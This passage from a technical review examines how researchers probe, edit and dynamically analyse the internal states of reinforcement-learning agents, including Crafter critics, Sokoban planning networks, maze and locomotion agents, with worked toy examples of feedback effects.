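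Naderi and colleagues studied an agent that has no memory and plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited one feature of an observation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed, rather than probing the agent's activations. For example, an agent in Crafter needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. They took 3,483 moments just before an agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each: one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither. The critic gave the highest estimate to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a random ranking.

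Other edits gave similar results. The critic's value estimate was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one in 99.3% of cases. In 82% of cases, the presence of water raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

Naderi and colleagues call this an implicit world model. They have good evidence that the critic responds to combinations of features, rather than simply adding a bonus whenever a diamond is in view. But the critic predicts only total future reward, not what the agent would observe. The diamond test uses moments when the agent is one action away from the reward. The critic can pass it by having learned that a reward usually follows when a diamond and an iron pickaxe are both present, without predicting that the diamond will move from the ground to the inventory.

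Naderi and colleagues also found that the critic's estimates are lower when the inventory is fuller, apparently because Crafter rewards each achievement only once and a full inventory usually means that the agent has already collected most rewards. When they swapped inventories between early and late moments of an episode, the later inventory lowered the estimate at both moments in 89% of cases. As a result, the critic's estimate for a scene with stone is typically lower if the agent has the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it. The estimate is reasonable as a forecast of remaining reward, but it would be a poor guide to what a pickaxe can do.

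The critic's estimates helped to explain why the agent killed itself by walking into lava in 69% of test episodes. In 72% of those cases, the estimate just beforehand was negative, meaning the critic predicted more losses than gains from then on. Starvation and thirst reduce the agent's reward as its health declines, whereas lava ends the episode without a penalty. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

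### Why a readable future need not be a plan

Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the fact that an agent's future positions can be decoded from its hidden state as evidence that it can plan. But if an agent moves in a regular way, its present position can be enough to predict its future one.

Take a robot that circles a pillar once every 40 steps. Let pₜ be its position relative to the pillar. Twenty steps later it is on the opposite side, at −pₜ. If a linear probe can read pₜ from the hidden state, another can read the position 20 steps ahead by reversing the signs of the weights. The same is true for any number of steps. If the robot turns by an angle ω around the pillar at each step, and its distance from the pillar grows by a factor c, then

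pₜ₊ₖ = cᵏ R(kω) pₜ

where R(kω) is a rotation by k times that angle. This is a linear function of pₜ, so a linear probe that can read the present position exactly can also read every future one. The robot could do all this with a fixed rule for turning, and no plan. The widening loops of the ForageWorld agents are less regular, but they have something of this form.

An agent can't go far in a few steps, even if it moves irregularly. A ForageWorld agent that is 40 squares from its starting point will still be at least 20 squares away 20 steps later, and it spends about a quarter of its time asleep. If the probe's target is position relative to the start, predicting that the agent will stay where it is could easily beat a guess based on average movement. This explanation would also fit the finding that position relative to the agent could not be read, if that means displacement from the agent's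 current position. A plan concerns where to go next, so it ought to show up in that displacement.

Wijmans and colleagues avoided this shortcut by decoding only the change in position. As a baseline, they trained the same decoder on hidden states from unrelated journeys. Decoding 100 steps into the past gave an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for the baseline. The decoders could also predict the change in position 10 steps ahead, but over longer periods they were no better than the baseline. They made large errors when the agent later had to turn back, which is understandable because an agent that could foresee a dead end would have avoided it.

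A fairer test for planning would give a rival probe the agent's current position and heading, its recent actions, the elapsed time, and its current observation, including its levels of hunger and thirst. Hunger matters because a hungry agent will probably go to food, whether or not it has chosen a route. The researcher could then compare moments when all of these inputs are nearly the same but the agent later visits different patches. If the hidden state at those moments predicts which patch the agent will visit, it already contains some information about the destination.

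This would still not show that the agent had compared possible routes. A joint model of the agent and its environment could contain the same information, and so could a habit of heading west after drinking.

A probe that beats all the baselines shows that training led the network to retain information that its sensors don't currently supply. This passes the first of the three tests for a representation, which requires the hidden state to carry information. Recordings can also hint at whether it passes the other two. Suppose a probe reads the lamp's position from a robot's hidden state, and on some runs its estimate is a metre too far left. If the robot also drives a metre too far left on those runs, the stored position is probably wrong and the robot is probably using it. But something else, such as a slipping wheel, could cause both errors. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the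 hidden state directly, as others have done with agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

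## Changing activations inside the agent

If a network uses a stored position to steer, changing that position should change where the agent goes in a predictable way. A researcher can test this by writing in new values, silencing some activations, or patching in values from another run. In a closed loop, the agent's next observations can shrink the effect of the change, hold it steady, or make it grow.

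### A patch in a feedback loop

Suppose a robot on a rail tries to stay at position 0. At each step its network estimates its position, x, and the robot moves by −0.5 times the estimate. The robot is at 0 and its estimate is accurate. A researcher then adds 1 to the estimate at every step.

In an open-loop replay of recordings made at position 0, the network receives the same observation at every step, estimates 1 and outputs a movement of −0.5. These movements add up to positions of −0.5, −1.0, −1.5 and so on without end.

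The replay predicts only the first movement correctly, because in a live run the robot senses that it has moved. After the first step it is at −0.5, so the patched estimate is 0.5 and the next movement is only −0.25. The robot continues to −0.75 and then −0.875, and it settles at −1, where the patched estimate is 0.

If the researcher patches only the first step, the live robot moves to −0.5 and then halves its distance from 0 at every step. The replay predicts it would stay at −0.5.

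More generally, let the robot move by −k times its estimate, and let the patch add p at every step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k(xₜ + p)

If the robot starts at 0, this gives

xₜ = −p(1 − (1 − k)ᵗ)

For any k between 0 and 2, the robot ends up at −p, so its final position shows how far the patch shifted the estimate. Its first movement, −kp, which is all a replay can measure, also depends on how strongly the estimate drives the action.

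The result changes if the robot can't see its position and has to remember it, updating its memory after each movement. A single patch then stays in memory until the robot has moved far enough to cancel it:

| Robot | Patch | First three positions | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees its position | First step only | −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 | Returns to 0 |
| Sees its position | Every step | −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 | Settles at −1 |
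| Remembers its position | First step only | −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 | Settles at −1 |
| Remembers its position | Every step | −0.5, −1.25, −2.125 | Keeps moving, by nearly 1 per step |

The second and third rows are identical, although one robot has a memory and the other doesn't. Readers therefore couldn't interpret a report that a patch "moved the robot by 1" unless they knew how long the patch lasted. Researchers should measure effects by comparing live runs that start from the same state, with and without the patch, and should report single-step and sustained patches separately. A single-step patch tests whether the network carries the altered information forward, while a sustained patch tests whether behaviour follows the information while it stays altered.

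### Probes and edits in Sokoban

Some of the most detailed tests on running agents come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board and moves one square at a time.

The agents in these studies use DRC, a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state is a stack of 32 grids, called channels, so every square of the board has its own set of activations. Training is model-free, with a reward for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for each step.

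Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes to predict what a DRC agent would do later in a level. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box from there, and another predicted the direction in which the agent itself would next move from there. Two more predicted the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill.

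They then used each probe to edit the hidden state. If h is the activations and w the probe's weights for the desired answer, the edit is

h′ = h + (w / ‖w‖²) · max(0, α − w·h)

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that answer to α. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the agent's action changed accordingly. The F1 score in the table would be 100 for a probe that found every case and raised no false alarms:

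| Probe | F1 score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Editing activations had a strong effect only with the box-direction probe. The next-box probe predicted well, but editing along its direction almost never worked, so its F1 score would have been a poor guide to what the agent uses.

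Many of the failed edits were meant to cause a push that would have trapped a box, and the agent did not make it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions at each moment and counted a success in the best-case column if any of them worked. This is a fair way to allow for bad pushes, but it also gives each edit three chances to succeed.

The effects usually ended when the editing stopped. In a nearly empty level, edits to the box direction steered the agent for four steps along a route the researchers had chosen. Once the edits stopped, the agent worked out a simpler route and took it. The robot that sees its position recovers from a single patch in a similar way. But the agent may also have recovered because the researchers edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was, which left the rest of the hidden state inconsistent with their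 chosen route.

### Steering a whole route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested sustained edits in another DRC agent. For each square, their linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. Also giving a probe the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about each square in the activations at that square.

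The decoded directions usually joined up across the board to form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first built a short route that the agent couldn't use because it couldn't get behind the box to push it, then replaced that route with a longer one. In others, it first assigned two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one.

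Bush and colleagues also gave the network boards with no agent on them. The network still built routes between boxes and targets, so these routes can't simply be a by-product of the agent's movements. When the researchers added a wall partway through a level that blocked an obvious route, the decoded route changed to avoid the wall.

To test whether the agent used these routes, they designed levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. In one type, the agent had to walk to the boxes. In the other, it had to push a box to a target. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short way at every step, and added a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long way until the agent took it. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long way. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size:

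| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each type had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 layouts.

The random vectors also worked in around 30% of cases, so disrupting the network's activity along the short way can apparently be enough to send the agent the long way. The probe vectors did much better, although their advantage was smallest for boxes in the first layer. A stricter baseline would use a vector with real content but the wrong direction.

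Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in over 90% of these levels, but in only 7% of cases in the 2024 study. The two figures measure different things. Bush and colleagues edited many squares for many steps, in levels designed to have two workable routes, and mostly while the agent was walking rather than pushing. The 2024 study edited single actions in difficult standard levels, when the agent was often pushing a box. A reader who saw only one of these figures would misjudge how much the agent uses this information.

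### Thinking time and pacing

If the hidden state holds a plan that the network is still improving, extra computing time should help. Researchers can provide this time by opening the loop for a few steps, repeatedly giving the network the first observation and discarding its actions.

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five such thinking steps and found that the decoded plan predicted its later behaviour better as the steps went on. In the 2024 study, six thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with these steps, it tended to fail without them by pushing its first box onto a target too early, which blocked the rest of the solution.

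Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during training. The versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from thinking time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the plan, but the ease of decoding and the gain from thinking time could also have increased separately during training.

The DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and leaves the board unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected it does this to gain computing time. When these circles began, the decoded plan was worse than usual (its F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at comparable moments in other levels), and it improved faster during the circles. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original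 path for at least 30 steps afterward in at least 60% of the levels.

The circles would look pointless in a record of the agent's movements, because the environment returns to exactly its earlier state. But the agent's hidden state has changed in the meantime, so the coupled system of agent and environment has not returned to its earlier state. The movement here serves the agent's internal computation, and only an experiment that separates movement from computation can reveal this.

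### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the DRC agent's plan to the weights that produce it. They inspected all 96 of the agent's channels and found that they could read most of the plan from them without a probe. For example, a high value on a square in one channel means that a box on that square will move right. They called 59 of the channels path channels because these represent the future movements of boxes or the agent.

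The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. The network's first layers activate path channels on squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Small sets of weights, which act in the same way on every square, extend each route by one square at a time. Some work forward from boxes and others backward from targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These stop a route and then spread back along it, which erases the dead end and lets another route develop.
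4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
5. The box's route passes to channels for the agent's movement, and from there to channels that hold only the next action.

Some channels represent moves due within about 10 steps, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, for example when one box must move right through it and another must later move down through it.

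The researchers tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. In one level, they reversed the sign of the negative values at a wall, and the network extended its route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented a route from being erased in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. In another level, they cut the connections between the channels for moving a box down and those for moving it right, and two competing routes both stayed active.

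They also predicted that the agent prefers shorter routes only because the network finishes building them sooner. To check, they started the network with two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each missing its last two squares. It completed both and kept the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it kept the shorter one.

The explanation also helped them fix a failure. The agent was trained on 10 by 10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. On large boards, the activations faded before a route was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25. This result is good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted how to change behaviour in levels unlike those in training.

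In 2024, the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search by comparing several plans. They had used a probe to look for a representation of each plan's value and found none. The later study found competing routes whose activation strengths determine which route survives. These strengths, which the earlier probe missed, therefore act somewhat like values.

The plan does well on the three tests for a representation. It predicts future moves, editing it changes those moves, and it can be wrong, as when a route passes through a wall. The 2025 paper also claims that the weights contain parts of a transition model, since they encode how each push would change a box's position. The weights encode this even for routes the agent never takes, so they supply some of what a world model needs, but they don't predict everything the agent would observe after a push.

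The explanation doesn't cover how the agent switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no obvious reason. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

### Moving the goal in a maze

Researchers can try to edit an agent's goal as well as its plan. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network has no recurrent memory, so it computes each action from the current image of the maze.

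About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels respond to the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed the most likely action at a junction in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the replacement changed the action in 11%. The difference is consistent with the channels mostly carrying the cheese's position. The 11% shows that they also carry something else, since replacing the activations should otherwise have had no effect when the position was the same.

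They then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value, at a chosen place in one channel. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was visible elsewhere. Because the network has no memory, they had to apply the edit at every step, as with the sustained patch to the robot that sees its position.

Mini and colleagues measured success across 13-by-13 mazes without cheese by taking the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to each chosen square. The score was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. These are averages per step, so they don't show how often the mouse reached the square. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a direct path of ten steps only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. The network tends to move towards the top right corner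 even without edits, so the edits don't fully explain the scores for squares on the way there.

Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that other parts of the network also track it.

### How edits can mislead

An edit can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. In the 2024 Sokoban study, large edits made the agent act at random. In the 2025 study, increasing the weights by more than 20% on large boards sometimes made the activations chaotic. If a researcher only checks whether behaviour changed, this damage can look like evidence that the agent uses the information.

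Ablation has the same problem. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state with its average value at the start of each step, the agent solved no levels. This shows that the network needs its hidden state, but not what it uses it for. To test the path channels, they used a gentler method, which erased each channel's value from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation. This kept the channel's values fairly normal but removed the information it carried from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference wasn't mainly due to the number of channels.

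Patching in activations from a real run avoids some unnatural values, because the network produced each of those activations during that run. The combination may still be unnatural if the patched channels reflect one maze and the rest of the network reflects another. Mini and colleagues patched in activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place, which gives an estimate of this side effect.

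Another weakness of editing along a probe's direction is that the probe gives weight to anything that helps it predict, including channels that only happen to vary with the plan. The 2025 study changed the box channels directly and redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the probe. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. The poor result in 2024 was therefore partly due to the probe. The 53.2% figure probably understates the effect of the movement channels, because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

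A probe also can't confirm that its own edit worked. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, analyses what happens when someone repeatedly edits a network until a probe reports the desired value. Let r be the error that the probe reports at the start, and q the fraction of it left after each edit. Let m be the true value minus the probe's reading at the start. Finally, let ρ be the relative difference between how much the true value and the probe's reading respond to an edit. After n edits, the true error is

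qⁿr − m − ρ(1 − qⁿ)r

Suppose the probe is accurate at first and measures an error of 1, but each edit moves the true value only half as much as the probe's reading. Then m is 0 and ρ is −0.5. After many edits, the probe measures no error, but the true error is still 0.5. The formula is exact only for linear systems, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual errors in 12 small transformers, which are not linear. These networks weren't agents in an environment, so the study didn't test errors that feed back through an agent's senses.

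Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake, because an edit may have little effect even when the agent uses the information. Suppose the robot on the rail keeps two copies of its estimate and acts on their average. Adding 1 to one copy would move the robot only to −0.5. If the robot ignored whichever copy disagreed with its sensors, the edit would do nothing. The DRC network stores its plan in several channels of each layer, partly because copies in different layers let a route grow by several squares per step. Silencing one channel could easily leave the agent's play unchanged, much as silencing 50 units that predicted free floor barely affected one of the navigation agents described earlier.

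The surroundings can act as another copy of the robot's position, because a robot that loses its stored position can recover it from the next camera image if the lamp is on. The researcher should therefore ablate the memory in the dark, and silence possible copies together as well as separately.

Edits can also have a high success rate without changing the agent's plan. In the 2025 study, the most effective edits, with success rates of 98.9% and 99.7%, were to the channels that hold the next action. These channels lie just before the output, so editing them is close to changing the action directly and would work nearly as well in an agent that never planned.

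### From puzzles to continuous movement

These studies show that model-free training can produce a plan that the agent uses. They are weaker evidence about whether a robot has such a plan, or where it might be stored. A DRC network has a set of activations for each square of the board, which makes it natural to store a route as a pattern on the grid. Many robot policies instead use a list of hidden units that aren't assigned to particular places. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other network designs, and other games, may lead to different algorithms.

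A visible board also reduces the need for memory. In 2024, researchers trained a feedforward network on Sokoban and could read its future box movements about as well as the DRC agent's, with an F1 score of 84.5. The feedforward network computed its plan anew at every step. Neither Sokoban nor the maze therefore tests whether an agent can keep track of something it can no longer see. Researchers could test this by hiding the board after the first few moves and editing the agent's plan while the board is hidden.

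The Sokoban board also changes only when the player moves, so the agent can walk in circles while its plan improves. A robot that has started to fall can't delay its response while it plans. Robots may have to rely more on quick corrections, and planning may matter only for slower decisions such as which doorway to use.

The effects of an edit also fade differently in a robot arm than in Sokoban. In Sokoban, an edit either changes a move or it doesn't, and a single wrong push can be permanent even if the network's plan recovers at once. A robot arm might respond to an edit by moving 3 millimetres to the left, then correct most of the error using its next camera image. Counting changed actions would make little sense for the arm. It would be better to test edits of several sizes, both for a single step and sustained over many, and record the whole movement that follows each one.

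Patching a walking robot is also difficult because its hidden state probably varies with its stride. If a researcher copies activations from a moment when the left foot is down into one when the right foot is down, the robot may stumble regardless of what else those activations contain. The two moments should match in stride, speed and posture, and differ only in the information under test, such as the direction of the goal. As a control, the researcher can patch between two matched moments with the same goal. If the robot stumbles just as often, the change of goal isn't causing the stumbling.

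## Analysing agent and environment as one dynamical system

The hidden state of a walking robot's network changes stride by stride, which makes it hard to patch. Dynamical analysis studies these changes. Researchers look for the states where a system settles and the paths it repeats, and measure how fast it recovers from a disturbance. They can analyse the network alone, with its input held constant, or the coupled system of agent and environment, and the results can differ greatly.

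### An oscillation that neither part has

Take the robot on a rail again, at distance y from its target. Its network has one hidden unit, h, which keeps a fading sum of the distances the robot has sensed. The motor moves the robot by −0.4 times that sum. At each step, both values change together:

h becomes 0.5h + y

y becomes y − 0.4h

A fixed point is a state that stays the same from one step to the next. If we freeze y at 1, h has a fixed point at 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Any gap between h and 2 halves at every step, so this fixed point is an attractor and h doesn't oscillate. The environment doesn't oscillate either if we hold h constant. The robot stays still when h is 0 and moves by −0.4 at every step when h is 1.

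When we connect them and start the robot at 1 with an empty memory, it swings back and forth:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.36 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.91 | −1.18 | −0.96 | −0.37 | 0.31 |

At step 3 the robot is exactly on target, but h still holds 1.35 from the approach, so the motor carries the robot past it.

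The period and the damping come from the eigenvalues of the two update rules taken together. An eigenvalue is a factor by which one step multiplies a certain pattern of disturbance. A complex pair means that the disturbance rotates as it grows or shrinks. Here the eigenvalues solve

λ² − 1.5λ + 0.9 = 0

which gives λ = 0.75 ± 0.58i. Their size is √0.9, or about 0.95, so the swings shrink by about 5% a step. Their angle is about 37.8 degrees, so a full cycle takes about 9.5 steps. With y frozen, the network's only eigenvalue is 0.5, which gives no hint of either number.

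Silencing h stops the oscillation, but so does clamping the robot to the rail. A researcher who only silenced h might wrongly conclude that the network contains an oscillator. Open-loop replay could mislead in the same way, because h oscillates whenever its recorded input does. Replay also makes the system look more stable than it is. If we disturb h during a replay, only 3% of the disturbance remains after five steps. In a live run, the disturbance also moves the robot, and the resulting swings are still about three-quarters of their original size.

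The same network behaves differently with a different motor. If the motor's factor is 0.05 instead of 0.4, the robot returns slowly to the target without overshooting. If the factor is 0.6, the swings grow by about 5% a step.

A real motor's limits can produce a limit cycle, a repeating path to which nearby states return. Suppose the motor's factor is 0.6 but it can't move the robot more than 1 unit per step. Small swings grow, while large ones shrink because the motor is too weak to sustain them. The robot ends up swinging about 1.7 units to either side, whether its swings started smaller or larger than that.

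Most networks are nonlinear, so their eigenvalues depend on the state. Linearisation replaces the network's rule with the matrix that best approximates it near a chosen state. The approximation is accurate only for small disturbances. For a coupled system, the matrix has four blocks, which describe how the network and the environment each affect themselves and each other. An analysis with frozen input keeps only the block for the network's effect on itself.

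### What a frozen input leaves out

Ger and Barak used the full matrix to study the network that learns to bring a moving mass to rest. Early in training, the coupled system is unstable, even though the network looks stable by itself because its recurrent weights are close to zero.

Their equations show why. They approximate the network's push on the mass as −k₁ times its position minus k₂ times its velocity. While the mass oscillates, each step multiplies its swings by

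√(1 + k₁ − k₂)

If the network responds only to position, k₂ is 0 and the swings grow no matter how gently it pushes. With k₁ at 0.1, they grow by about 5% a step. Raising k₂ to 0.2 makes them shrink by about 5% a step instead. Progress therefore stalls until the network can infer velocity.

According to Ger and Barak, this stall lasts so long because changes that improve control over the next few steps tend to make the system less stable in the long run. When they trained copies from the same starting point, short episodes made the coupled system less stable and long episodes made it more stable.

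The network's own eigenvalues are sometimes informative. In another task, a network had to follow a target whose movement combined several frequencies, and the network's eigenvalues changed each time it mastered a new one. The target's movement does not depend on the agent's actions, so the network has to match a rhythm from outside the loop.

Freezing the input can hide a network's behaviour even when there is no loop between agent and environment. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences of symbols with particular statistics. With the noise switched off, every trajectory went to a single fixed point. With the noise on, the state circled along closed orbits, lingering in regions that corresponded to different symbols. Searching for fixed points without input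 would therefore have missed the behaviour the networks were trained to produce.

Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, faced a similar difficulty with simulated insects. Their agents have to find the source of an odour that arrives in irregular puffs, in wind that may change direction. Each agent senses the odour at its current location and the wind relative to its own heading, and has a recurrent network of 64 units. They trained 14 agents and analysed the five that performed best.

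They found no fixed points in these networks, and concluded that existing methods based on fixed points did not apply. Instead they linearised the networks at states the agents had visited, with the sensory input set to zero. An eigenvalue λ smaller than 1 in size then gives a timescale, roughly how many steps a disturbance lasts:

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

Most of the timescales were under 12 steps, or about half a second, although the longest in one agent was 56.5 steps. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the task mostly needs short memories.

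But these timescales describe the network without its feedback loop through the environment. For the robot on a rail, the network's own timescale is 1.4 steps, while the coupled system's is 19 steps. Similarly, an odour puff can still affect an agent's position and heading after its trace in the network has faded. Zero input is also an unusual condition for an agent in a constant wind. The comparison of network types is better evidence about memory. Feedforward agents that received more past observations did better when the wind changed direction, and recurrent agents did better still.

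### Cycles in walking, searching and mazes

Many agents repeat their movements, and researchers often find a matching loop in the hidden state. It is harder to tell whether the network generates the loop or follows a rhythm in its input.

Rush and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, to walk at a commanded speed and direction. Its network receives 176 measurements, including joint angles, body velocity and the depth of the terrain. These measurements pass through a recurrent layer of 128 cells, and the network outputs 12 joint torques. During steady walking, the recurrent state traced a smooth, nearly circular path, while the torques traced roughly a figure eight.

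The researchers compared the two paths with a measure called trajectory tangling:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋₜ − ẋₜ′‖² / (‖xₜ − xₜ′‖² + ε)

Here xₜ is the state at time t, ẋₜ is its velocity, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tangling is high when two similar states are about to move in very different directions. If ε is 0.1, a point that moves around a circle of radius 1 in 2π units of time has a tangling of about 1. A figure eight of similar size, with the same lap time, has a tangling of about 40 where it crosses itself.

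A system that runs without input can't cross its own path, because its current state alone determines where it goes next. Even a near-crossing is risky, since a little noise could push the system onto the wrong path. The path of the torques can cross itself safely because other parts of the network control them. Rush and colleagues found less tangling in the recurrent state than in the torques, both during forward walking and across opposite movements such as walking left and right.

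This is consistent with the recurrent layer sustaining the rhythm but doesn't prove it, because the layer also receives the angles and speeds of the swinging legs. A network that passively smoothed those signals could also trace an untangled loop.

To test whether the loop was stable, the researchers gave the walking robot a sudden change in velocity. Its recurrent state returned to its usual path within one or two strides. They say this confirms a stable limit cycle, but the result comes from one agent and one push. The test was also a live run, so the legs and the ground helped bring the state back. At most, the result shows that the robot and its surroundings together have a limit cycle that is visible in the recurrent state.

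The same uncertainty applies to the simulated insects. After about a second without odour, the insects begin to spiral or weave. Singh and colleagues found an approximate limit cycle in the hidden state during this search. While an agent follows the plume, its hidden state moves through a funnel-shaped region. The researchers saw both patterns in four of the five agents.

A spiralling agent keeps turning relative to the wind, so the wind it senses also rotates. The loop in its hidden state might come from the network, from this rotating signal, or from both. One could test this by holding the wind input constant once the agent starts to spiral. If the hidden state still circles, the network can generate the rhythm by itself.

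*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) defines its cycles in the coupled system of agent and environment from the start. The agent moves through 10-by-10 mazes and sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. When it reaches the goal, Jin and Jia return it to the start but leave its hidden state unchanged, so it can use what it has learned on the next attempt. They trained it by repeatedly mutating networks and favouring those with the shortest final routes. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

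They combine the agent's square, q, and its hidden state, h, into one state (q, h). A cycle exists if both return to nearly the same values after some number of steps. To see whether a cycle attracts nearby states, they disturb it slightly and estimate a Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of the disturbance's size changes. For the robot on a rail, the exponent is ln 0.95, or about −0.05.

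Jin and Jia report exponents that peak near −0.004 for the trained network and +0.028 for a random one. They also describe values from −0.1 to −0.4 as typical of mature, stable cycles. At −0.1, a disturbance halves in about 7 steps, but at −0.004 it takes about 170 steps, which is probably several laps of the maze.

The researchers also create part of the cycle by returning the agent to the start. Any agent that takes the same route every time will repeat its positions even if it has no memory.

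They try to show that the agent has internalised the cycle by playing a recorded sequence of observations to the network over and over, from random starting states. They keep only the runs in which the network's actions match the original ones. In this open-loop replay, the repeating input can itself force a repeating response. The robot on a rail would pass a similar test although its network has no rhythm. Discarding the other runs also hides how often the network returns to the cycle.

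### Changing a state that keeps moving

Interventions can show what these moving patterns do. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated rat with 38 controllable joints and tendons to perform four tasks: jumping over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a bowl, and tapping an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The rat had to identify the current task from what it saw.

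The agent's network has a recurrent core, trained to predict reward, and one or more recurrent policy layers that produce movement. The researchers used a method that finds the planes in which activity rotates most. Because this method tends to emphasise rotation, the differences between layers are more informative than the rotations themselves. Activity rotated more slowly in the core than in the policy layers. Rotations in the policy layers tracked movements such as the running stride, while those in the core tracked longer stages of the task, such as approaching a reward.

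In the tapping task, silencing 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that the rat used to reach the orb. When the researchers silenced core units instead, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. This suggests that the policy layer helps produce the jump and the core helps aim it. The result comes from two trained agents.

Merel and colleagues also recorded the average sequence of activity during a movement and wrote it into the network at another time. This sometimes made the rat spin, and worked more reliably in layers close to the motor output. The effect also depended on the rat's posture and what it was already doing. The same sequence of hidden states can therefore produce different movements, as one would expect if part of the skill depends on the body.

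Jin and Jia first found ten directions in their maze agent's hidden state (its memory) that had correlations above 0.8 with the shape of the agent's path. They then inserted hidden states from the best runs, which cut the time the agent took to settle on a good route from about 250 steps to about 50. It still took about 50 steps when they randomised everything except the strongly correlated directions, but about 250 when they randomised those directions instead.

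The inserted memory evidently contains something useful about the route. But 250 steps is also the normal figure, so the last result shows only that randomising those directions removes the benefit of the insertion. Jin and Jia also report that disturbing the directions doubled path length and halved success, which is better evidence that the agent normally uses them. They call the memory a world model, but an agent could benefit from a stored route even if it couldn't predict what would happen off it. It would help to insert a memory from a different maze and see whether the agent tries to follow the wrong route.

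### Comparisons with brains

Researchers often ask whether the activity inside these agents resembles neural activity in animals. In monkeys that pedal forwards and backwards, motor cortex activity is much less tangled than muscle activity. Rush and colleagues found the same contrast between their robot's recurrent state and its torques.

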